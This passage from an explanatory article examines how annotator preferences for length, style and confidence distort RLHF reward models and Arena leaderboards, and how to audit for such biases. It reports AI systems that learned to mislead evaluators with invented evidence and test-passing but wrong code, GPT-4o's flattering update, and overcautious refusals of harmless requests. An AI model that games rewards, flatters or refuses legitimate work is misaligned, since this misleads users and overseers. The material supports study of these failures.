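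To separate the effect of length on reward from everything else, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token ranges (a token is a word or part of one). They compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each group, then averaged the differences across groups. If RLHF had simply made answers better, the reward would have risen about as much within the groups as it did overall.

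| Dataset | Preferred answer was the longer one | Average length before RLHF | Average length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27.2% |

WebGPT's annotators only slightly preferred longer answers, yet the trained model's answers more than doubled in length, and all but about 2% of the gain in reward came with the extra words. The 2% is rough because answers before and after training overlapped so little in length that few of them were comparable. With a gentler version of the training, which left more overlap, the share not tied to length was 15.1%. The method also attributes to length the effect of anything that comes with it, such as additional facts, so the other 98% didn't necessarily come from padding.

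Some of the exaggeration happened before optimisation began. When the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models had low confidence on most of their training pairs. The pairs with high-confidence predictions tended to be ones where the longer answer was preferred, and the models' confident errors came mostly from favouring the longer answer.

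These experiments also provide some evidence on optimisation strength. Their standard penalty was 0.04, which corresponds to a $k$ of 25, well above the strengths in the invented example. Tripling the penalty, which lowers $k$ to about 8, cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120 but made almost no difference to length on the other two datasets.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model, which had been learned from thousands of preferences, with a formula that only measured how close an answer came to a target length. Training on this formula worked about as well as ordinary RLHF. In comparisons with the model before RLHF, the length-trained model won 56% on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD, while the ordinary RLHF model won 58%, 58% and 63%.

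The judges in these comparisons were language models standing in for people, and they may prefer longer answers themselves. But length can't fully explain their verdicts. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers than training with the length reward did, but won only 48% and 52% of the time. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the penalty for departing from the base model, which discourages repetition and rambling, so the model has to fill the space with something more descriptive. The models were small and date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

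### Assertiveness before and after RLHF

None of these studies analyses confident wording in the same way, and the most direct comparison provides only limited evidence. Hosking and colleagues plotted the average quality scores of several models against annotators' ratings of their assertiveness. At the same quality, Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than the other models, and Command 52B, a model from the company Cohere, sounded the least assertive. Llama 2 had gone through RLHF, whereas Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without having it generate new answers for a reward model to score during training. The researchers offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

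The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The two models come from different companies, one is four times the size of the other, and the researchers say the training details aren't comparable. Both models also learned from human preferences, so neither shows how a model behaves without such training. The Llama 2 base model might already have written more assertively than Command's base model.

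Llama 2 wasn't always assertive, either. When asked for a sloe gin recipe with no instruction about tone, it warned that making the drink at home might be illegal and suggested "safe and legal alternatives", while Command gave a recipe. Llama 2's tone changed much more than Command's when the researchers asked for caution or confidence, which may reflect training that rewards visible compliance. Measuring the effect of RLHF on assertiveness would require rating the same model before and after RLHF, at several optimisation strengths.

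### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones for the same models before and after RLHF. Their results are widely known but now in serious doubt.

In the question-answering task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had more reason to care about accuracy than most annotators do. The researchers trained the model against two different reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments,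 made without a time limit.

In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it. The reward did not use human labels. The researchers had noticed that evaluators tended to write two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests available for its problem.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
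|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the second reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance. The last column covers only the questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so it isn't affected by one version facing more questions it couldn't answer. Evaluators put in no less effort after training, using the full three minutes on questions both times and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

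Wen and colleagues read the answers and found that the trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluators' first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model did become more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

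In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original paper's code. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit, and may account for much of the effect. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no support for the original claims. A sceptical commenter on a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, says that Wen has defended the setup as realistic.

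One failed replication doesn't settle the other two experiments, but the numbers in the table are no longer good evidence about ordinary RLHF. They may still illustrate what happens when a model can raise its reward by persuading people but not easily by being right. The critics accept the underlying idea. In another copy of the post, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they write that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has already happened in production systems.

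### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

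OpenAI traced GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company says the changes reduced the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had already said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

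The formula for the optimal model shows how adding one signal could do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs data score it 0.5 higher. An equal mix of the two then scores the flattering answer 0.1 higher. If a model starts out flattering half of the time, training at strength 10 on the main reward alone reduces flattery to 5%, while training on the mix raises it to 73%.

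Thumbs data differ from pairwise preferences because users rate one answer at a time, and many never rate any. The case therefore isn't direct evidence about how annotators choose between two answers. It does resemble author-coupled labelling, since the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt.

The update also got past OpenAI's checks. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and that testers had instructions to check tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give some people the new version and others the old one. Those users were giving much the same short-term approval that had gone into the reward, so a model trained to win it was likely to pass.

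## How annotator biases affect leaderboards

Leaderboards also use people's preferences to rank finished models. The best known is Chatbot Arena, a public voting site renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

### From anonymous votes to ratings

Visitors to Arena compare answers from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if they come before the site reveals the names. This keeps a company's reputation out of the vote, but voters still see each model's style.

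Arena then gives each language model a score $\beta$, choosing the scores that best predict the votes under the Bradley–Terry model. Multiplying the scores by about 174 puts them on the Elo scale that Wu and Aji used. Arena can compare two models that were never paired directly, because shared opponents link their scores.

Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also describes filters that discard some votes by limiting very common prompts, removing conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name, and excluding users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

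### Why more votes don't help

Suppose two models give equally accurate and useful answers, but one formats them more neatly and wins 55% of their battles for that reason alone. The log-odds of 55% are 0.20, so the neater model's rating settles about 35 points higher. More votes narrow the margin of error without removing that lead. In a recent table from Arena, the margin of error is 7 points for a model with about 10,000 votes and 3 points for one with about 88,000.

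Careless voters do less harm, because random votes shrink the gap between two models without changing which one is ahead. Opposite tastes can cancel out. If as many voters dislike lists as like them, and just as strongly, lists make no difference on average. Only a taste that most voters share moves the ratings, and Arena's filters can't catch it because sincere voters who like tidy answers don't vote in an unusual way.

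A lead of 35 points matters a great deal near the top of the leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, the first model had 1,527 points and the tenth had 1,501, so the first would be expected to beat the tenth only about 54% of the time. Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the best and worst rank it could plausibly have, but this covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes.

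### Style control

In August 2024 the research group behind the site tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds the style of the two answers to the regression:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_s\gamma_s z_s)}}$$

Here $z_s$ is the difference between the two answers on style feature $s$, and $\gamma_s$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the researchers divided the difference between the answers by their total, $(f_A-f_B)/(f_A+f_B)$, and then put the ratios on a common scale. Before scaling, the ratio is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

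The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because the same model doesn't always write the longer answer. Suppose model A beats model B 62% of the time when its answer is one unit longer, and 50% of the time when its answer is one unit shorter. The log-odds are 0.49 and 0, so half the difference, 0.245, is the effect of one unit of length. The average, also 0.245, is A's lead when the answers are equally long, which equals 43 rating points. If A writes the longer answer in 90% of their battles, it wins 61% overall, and an ordinary rating would put it 76 points ahead.

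LMSYS reported these coefficients:

| Feature | Length and formatting controlled | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If the regression measures length in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 rating points. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression also includes length. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore probably a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

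The adjustment changed some ranks considerably. The table shows models from 2024, before and after controlling for all four features. "Hard prompts" is a separate leaderboard for more demanding questions.

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
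| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had ranked level with much larger ones largely because of how they presented their answers. But we can't tell from a feature's coefficient how much it affects a particular model. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th, presumably because its answers contained less formatting than its rivals'.

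### Tone and emojis

Length and formatting leave out much of what people mean by style. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added each answer's emoji count and tone to these measures. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so part of the advantage may come from better models also being more enthusiastic. In the regression, which accounts for the model, a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a negative tone −0.043, both much smaller in magnitude than the 0.238 for length. Emojis had almost no effect once tone was accounted for, with a coefficient of −0.004. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants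 an insult.

Adjusting for tone and emojis, as well as formatting and length, lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7's rank.

### What the leaderboard adjusts for now

Style control now seems to be the default for the main text ranking, and Arena offers the table without it as a separate view. In August 2025, Arena announced that its leaderboard for models that search the web would return to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings because style had different effects there. The effects of style may also vary within a leaderboard, but style control uses one length coefficient for all the votes in a regression. Voters may welcome extra length in a travel plan but find it tiresome in a reply to a yes-or-no question.

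Sentiment control doesn't appear to have become part of the default leaderboard. LMArena said in 2025 that it would soon add sentiment control to every category, but its published leaderboard history includes versions with and without style control and none with sentiment control.

Arena added two other corrections in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena gave each bias its own term in the regression, as it had for length. Correcting for position is much safer than correcting for length, because being on the left never makes an answer better.

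### Where style control fails

Style control can't remove the effect of a feature that nobody has measured. When voters prefer confident answers, the regression counts that preference as part of a confident-sounding model's strength. If confident wording adds 0.3 to the log-odds of a vote, whether or not the confidence is justified, a model that always writes this way gains 52 points over one that never does. Controlling for length will remove some of this gain only if confident answers tend to be longer or shorter than hesitant ones.

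In one of LMArena's examples of a very positive tone, a user asked which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The model answered James Dean, adding emojis, the year of the dog's death, stories about rides in Dean's Porsche and a list of sources. The actor was almost certainly William Shatner, who kept Dobermans and played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*. Sentiment control could correct for the cheerful tone and style control for the length, but neither would penalise the false answer or the invented evidence.

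The adjustment can also be too harsh. If longer answers win partly because they contain more useful information, the coefficient for length includes the value of that information, and a model that writes informative answers loses credit it deserves. If the whole effect of length came from useful content, a model whose answers were one unit longer than its rivals' would unfairly lose about 43 points. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, citing step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. It hoped to run randomised trials, which could show different voters the same text with and without formatting.

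An adjusted rating estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. That may not be what a user wants to know when some of an answer's detail is useful, so an adjusted rating isn't simply a more accurate one.

Style also leaves most votes unexplained. Liu (2026), a blogger who analysed about 140,000 battles, tried to predict the winner from style features alone and scored 0.656, a real but modest improvement on the 0.5 expected from guessing. A measure of sycophancy had no statistically significant effect, but flattery is hard to measure automatically, so voters may still be responding to it.

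### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the public release ranked near the top of LMArena's leaderboard. It was listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

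LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard, and changed its policy. The published battles are enough to show how the model won votes, but a rating estimated from that many battles would be precise only to within about 15 points.

The experimental model's rank fell when LMArena controlled for style and tone in a sentiment analysis from the same month, so presentation had contributed to its success. But the model may also have given more useful answers than the public one, so we can't attribute the whole difference to style.

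Meta's model is a clear example of optimising for a leaderboard. The votes may have accurately measured preferences for the experimental version, but people couldn't download that version. Arena now requires a developer that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

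### Private testing and training on votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised the site for letting some developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they liked. It counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to the Llama 4 release.

Releasing only the highest-scoring of several tested versions favours developers who test more, even if none of their versions is any better. With 2,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 8 points. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions, we would expect the highest score to be about 16 points too high through luck alone.

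In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena called some of the recommendations constructive and promised to say explicitly that every developer may test several versions, and to mark retired models more clearly. It also argued that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. This is right for the part of the bias that comes from luck. If the lucky version gets another 8,000 votes, the original 2,000 make up a fifth of its total, and the expected error falls from 16 points to about 3.

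New votes won't correct a leaderboard score that was raised by style. If a developer privately tests 27 versions of a model that differ in tone and picks the one that voters find most charming, its advantage is real in the sense that new voters will like it too, and their votes will confirm its high score. Private testing then works like best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, with the public as the reward model.

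Since September 2025, the site has labelled a score "preliminary" if its votes came from anonymous testing, and the label stays until the released model has collected enough new votes. Developers can still test several versions. The label protects the ranking much better against lucky scores than against a version chosen for its style.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that companies with closed models received far more Arena data than developers of open ones. In its experiments, adding this data to a model's training raised performance by up to 112% on a test built from Arena prompts. Some of that gain may come from useful training on the kinds of questions people ask, but a model trained on the votes also learns what these voters like, including any taste for confident or elaborate answers. Under its current policy, Arena still shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased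 models.

The votes now also affect rankings that involve no new voters. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, in July 2026 the site launched AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models built from millions of its users' preferences. Any shared taste those reward models have learned can therefore influence the automatic ranking.

### Votes against refusals

Some of the strongest preferences on Arena are unrelated to length or layout. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method, WIMHF, to look for features that predict people's choices in seven preference datasets. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, and controlled for length.

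In the Arena data, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues list for the site. Formatting with headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19 points. This increase seems to conflict with the small formatting coefficients from LMSYS, but Movva and colleagues didn't account for which model wrote each answer. If better models use more formatting, part of the increase comes from their quality. The two analyses also covered different prompts.

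Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters often chose toxic answers over refusals, while annotators for HH-RLHF tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Refusing a dangerous request therefore does little to raise a model's Arena rating, and may lower it. Votes against refusals are often fair, though, such as when a model won't explain how to kill a process on a computer because of the word "kill".

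To measure the effect, the researchers flipped the labels that favoured unsafe answers and recalculated the ratings. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 Elo points. A model rated 50 points above another wins 57% of the time, and 50 points is about twice the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

The original ratings accurately recorded what voters chose. Flipping a vote replaces the voter's judgement with the researchers' view of what is safe. It also has a larger effect than discarding the vote, because it gives the other model a win. The new ratings are best read as a test of how sensitive the leaderboard is to one disputed preference. They show that it is very sensitive, which controlling for length would not have revealed.

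### Votes and factual accuracy

In July 2026, Arena directly compared votes with the accuracy of answers. It randomly sampled about 130,000 battles from its text leaderboard and 40,000 from Search, and used software to extract more than two million factual claims that could be looked up online. Search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena calibrated these estimates against claims with verified labels.

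About 87% of claims in the text battles and 89% in the Search battles were true. Web access seems to have made little difference, but the comparison is imprecise because Arena sends questions that need current information to Search.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' popularity with voters and their factual accuracy. It concluded that Anthropic's models are generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models are generally more factual. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 lost the most when accuracy counted for more.

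This fits Hosking and colleagues' 2023 finding that people's overall scores under-represent factual errors. But a weak correlation between models' average scores doesn't show that voters ignored errors in particular battles. If most models are about equally accurate, usefulness and style will decide most votes even when voters care a lot about truth. A refusal also contains no false claims, but it should still lose if the question was reasonable. A stronger test would measure how often voters choose the clearly more accurate of two answers, with length and tone held fixed.

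Arena now lets visitors combine the two measures. It chooses ratings that minimise

$$\text{loss} = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. $L_{\text{votes}}$ measures how badly the ratings predict people's choices, and $L_{\text{facts}}$ measures how badly they predict which answer was more factual. For the second part, Arena averages the probabilities that an answer's claims are true, and the answer with the higher average wins by a margin that depends on the gap. The weight $w$ is 0.25.

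The scoring is lenient towards answers without factual claims. If only one answer makes claims, the battle counts as a tie when those claims are mostly true, and that answer loses when they are mostly false. Battles in which neither answer makes a claim don't count towards this part.

Unlike style control, this adjustment can penalise an unfounded claim no matter how confidently or briefly a model states it. But because Arena averages over claims, an answer with one true statement scores higher than one with nine true statements and a false one, even if the false one is trivial. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives much the same example, calls the checking "very pedantic" and explains that this is why votes keep most of the weight.

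Most of the top models by popularity lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. Some of this decline would happen with any second measure, because a model that is exceptional on one measure will usually be less exceptional on another that is only weakly related to it. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that popular models won votes through inaccuracy.

The audit checks whether a claim is true, so it also doesn't show whether links impress voters. An answer can make a true claim while citing a page that doesn't support it. Visitors see the combined ranking only if they switch it on, so most still see a ranking that depends on votes.

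## Testing a dataset for a suspected bias

Arena compared votes with accuracy across whole models. An auditor who suspects a particular bias, such as a preference for confident wording, can look at individual choices instead. The rate at which annotators agree, which most datasets already include, is very little help in detecting bias.

### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose five annotators judge a pair independently, and each chooses the wrong answer with probability 0.6 because it sounds more sure of itself. The majority is wrong whenever at least three of them are:

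$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2+\binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4+0.6^5 = 0.346+0.259+0.078 \approx 0.68$$

Voting has made the labels worse, since a single annotator would have been wrong only 60% of the time. With 25 annotators, the majority would be wrong about 85% of the time. Extra votes help only if each annotator is right more often than not, and the auditor can't tell this from the agreement rate. Two annotators agree on $0.6^2+0.4^2$, or 52%, of pairs whether each is right 60% of the time or wrong 60% of the time.

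Filtering for agreement can hide a bias. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgements per pair and kept the three that agreed most. This is a sensible way to remove careless outliers, but if three of five annotators believe a confident false claim and the other two look it up, the filter keeps the three wrong labels and discards the two right ones.

An auditor can also test whether annotators agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recommend repeating some items, rewording others and changing the presentation order. They found a PRISM participant who scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

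Inconsistency can also push results in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts after filtering can still be wrong, because someone who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass a repeat test while measuring the wrong thing. An annotator who consistently prefers confident wording would also pass.

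### Re-labelling with fact-checks

To find out whether labels are wrong, the auditor needs to compare them with more reliable judgements. The usual method is to draw a random sample of pairs, hide the original labels, and have subject experts check each claim against sources. The experts should record the accuracy of each answer separately from which one they prefer, or the audit will only replace the annotators' taste with their own. The auditor can then count how often annotators chose the less accurate answer, and check whether they did so more often when that answer sounded more confident.

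Hosking and colleagues found many missed errors this way, but a single careful reading still misses some. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical answers, reports that first-pass annotators overlooked both major and minor errors that adjudicators later confirmed. Adding a language model as another reader turned up more candidate errors, though it supplemented the annotators rather than replacing them. An audit with one expert per answer will therefore probably report too few errors. Adjudicators may still disagree over what counts as an error, so the audit should publish the disputed cases.

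Planting the errors avoids much of this uncertainty. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had one model write two answers of roughly five to eight sentences to each of 100 prompts. They then changed one to three facts in one of the answers, such as a name or a date, and tried to keep the style the same. Three annotators chose the more accurate answer in about 63% of their judgements, chose the altered one in about 19%, and called a tie in 18%.

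Because the two answers were similar in style, this result measures how well annotators catch errors when little else differs. An auditor could use it as a baseline, then repeat the test with the altered answer in a more confident tone to see how much further accuracy falls.

Readers can judge a re-labelling audit only if its method is published. Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the subject, says that it examined 500 of Arena's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It describes two of the votes but does not explain how it chose the 500, who judged them, or whether the judges could see the original vote. Two people choosing at random between two options would disagree about 50% of the time, so a figure of 52% would make the votes worthless as a guide to quality. However, an unusual sample or a strict way of counting ties could also produce that figure, and readers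 cannot tell which explanation is correct.

Even a well-run audit of this kind measures only how often the labels are wrong. If annotators chose a false answer that was confident, long and neatly formatted, the experts' verdict doesn't show which of these features led to the choice.

### Distractor answers

To test whether one bad (or good) impression of an answer influences all of its ratings, an auditor can add distractors, which are answers with a deliberate flaw, and check the ratings that the flaw should not affect. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong prompt, annotators marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction as well as for irrelevance, though not for repetition.

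This test requires annotators to rate several qualities separately, so an auditor can't apply it afterwards to a dataset that records only choices. Answering the wrong question is also a very obvious flaw, so it may affect the other ratings even if a hesitant tone would not. A distractor for tone would state the same facts more hesitantly, and any drop in its accuracy rating would be due to the wording.

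### Regression and confounders

For a finished dataset, the auditor can regress the choices on the differences between the two answers:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c\,+\,b\,\Delta C\,+\,a\,\Delta T\,+\,d\,\Delta L)}}$$

Here $\Delta C$ is how much more confident answer A sounds than answer B, $\Delta T$ is how much more accurate it is, and $\Delta L$ is how much longer it is. The constant $c$ accounts for any tendency to choose the answer in A's position. The coefficient $b$ measures how strongly a confident tone affects the choice between answers of equal accuracy and length.

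An auditor who doesn't control for accuracy can find a bias that doesn't exist. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs, each pair has a confident answer and a hedged one, and the confident answers are more often accurate. One group of annotators cares only about accuracy. They choose the accurate answer 80% of the time and guess when the two are equally accurate, so they pick the confident answer more than half the time. Another group ignores accuracy and picks the confident answer 59% of the time.

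| Which answer is accurate | Pairs | Confident answer wins, accuracy-minded group | Confident answer wins, confidence-minded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the confident one | 400 | 320 | 236 |
| Both or neither | 500 | 250 | 295 |
| Only the hedged one | 100 | 20 | 59 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 590 | 590 |

Both groups choose the confident answer 590 times in total, but the middle rows show how they differ. When the answers are equally accurate, the accuracy-minded group splits evenly and the confidence-minded group does not. When only the hedged answer is accurate, the accuracy-minded group chooses the confident one 20% of the time, compared with 59% for the confidence-minded group.

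An audit for truth most needs those 100 conflicting pairs. With everything else equal, the log-odds of choosing the confident answer are $a+b$ when it is the accurate one, $b$ when the two answers are equally accurate, and $b-a$ when it is the false one. An auditor can therefore use pairs of equal accuracy to test whether confidence affects labelers' choices, and conflicting pairs to test directly whether it outweighs truth. If the confident answer were also the accurate one in every pair, the auditor could estimate only the sum $a+b$, and collecting more labels would not separate $a$ from $b$.

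The control for accuracy also has to be reliable. If the fact-checkers miss half of the accuracy differences in the table and label those pairs "both or neither", that row grows to 750 pairs, and the accuracy-minded group chooses the confident answer in 420 of them, or 56%. The regression would then show a preference for confidence that this group doesn't have. Sharma's analysis of HH-RLHF has the same weakness.

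The auditor should also control for accuracy using the fact-checkers' ratings rather than the annotators' own. If annotators prefer confident wording because it makes false claims look true, then controlling for their accuracy ratings removes the effect under study.

Other stylistic features need controls too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that these features tend to occur together, as lists and length did in LMSYS's data, and that each carries some information about quality. Like style control, a regression can't account for unmeasured features, but it uses the same labels that will train the model.

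### How many pairs an audit needs

Only pairs that differ in the suspected feature can reveal a preference for it. To detect that annotators choose the confident answer with probability $p$ instead of 0.5, the number of independent pairs is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the audit would detect a real preference of this size four times out of five. Detecting a 55% preference ($p = 0.55$) takes about 780 pairs, a 60% preference about 190, and a 52% preference about 4,900. If only a quarter of the pairs in a dataset differ in confidence, detecting a 55% preference requires drawing more than 3,100 pairs. With 100 pairs, an audit can reliably detect only a preference of about 64% or more, so a null result from a small audit is weak evidence that there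 is no bias.

These numbers are for a plain count, and adding controls usually raises them. The conflicting pairs also need a large enough sample of their own, and they make up only a tenth of the total in the table above.

The pairs must also be independent, and labels from one person usually aren't. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard correction from survey statistics, the Kish design effect. If labels come in clusters of $m$ and the correlation within a cluster is $\rho$, the auditor must divide the number of labels by

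$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Suppose 20 annotators label 39 pairs each, for 780 in total, and $\rho$ is 0.05 because some people like confident answers more than others do. The divisor is 2.9, and the 780 labels are worth about 270 independent ones. With 39 labels each, the audit would need 58 annotators. Asking the same 20 people for more labels could never bring the effective number above 400, because $20/0.05=400$. (This applies to conclusions about annotators in general. An auditor who only wants to describe the choices these 20 people made has a smaller problem.)

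### Rewriting answers with RATE

Real datasets may contain too few conflicting pairs, or pairs that differ in ten ways at once. The alternative is to make counterfactual pairs. The difficulty is that the language models that rewrite the answers also tidy up things they were told to leave alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting every answer twice. Their procedure, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, measures how much a feature changes a reward model's score:

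1. Collect prompts and answers, and label each answer as having the feature or lacking it.
2. Instruct a language model to switch the feature and change nothing else. A confident answer becomes hedged, for instance.
3. Instruct the model to switch the feature back in the rewritten answer. The hedged version becomes confident again.
4. Set the original aside and score the two rewrites. The effect for this answer is the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it.
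5. Average the effects over all the answers.

One test shows why the second rewrite is needed. The researchers added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the opening letter affected a reward model's scores. The true effect should have been zero. One misspelt review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, but also corrected the typing errors unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected version to begin with a vowel again, it still scored −5.6. Both rewrites had clean spelling, so comparing them gave the correct difference of zero.

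As the researchers added more typing errors, the estimates from unpaired answers and from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

The errors cancel if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Rewriting for tone may well violate the first condition. A model told to sound certain may delete a true caveat, and one told to sound cautious may add a caveat or leave out a useful detail. The two versions then differ in content, and rewriting twice doesn't fix this. Anyone who uses RATE on confident wording should check the facts in both versions. Reber and colleagues accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

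On several leading reward models, simple comparisons of long and short answers gave much larger effects of length than RATE's corrected estimates did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This finding concerns reward models' scores and doesn't contradict the experiments in which people preferred longer answers.

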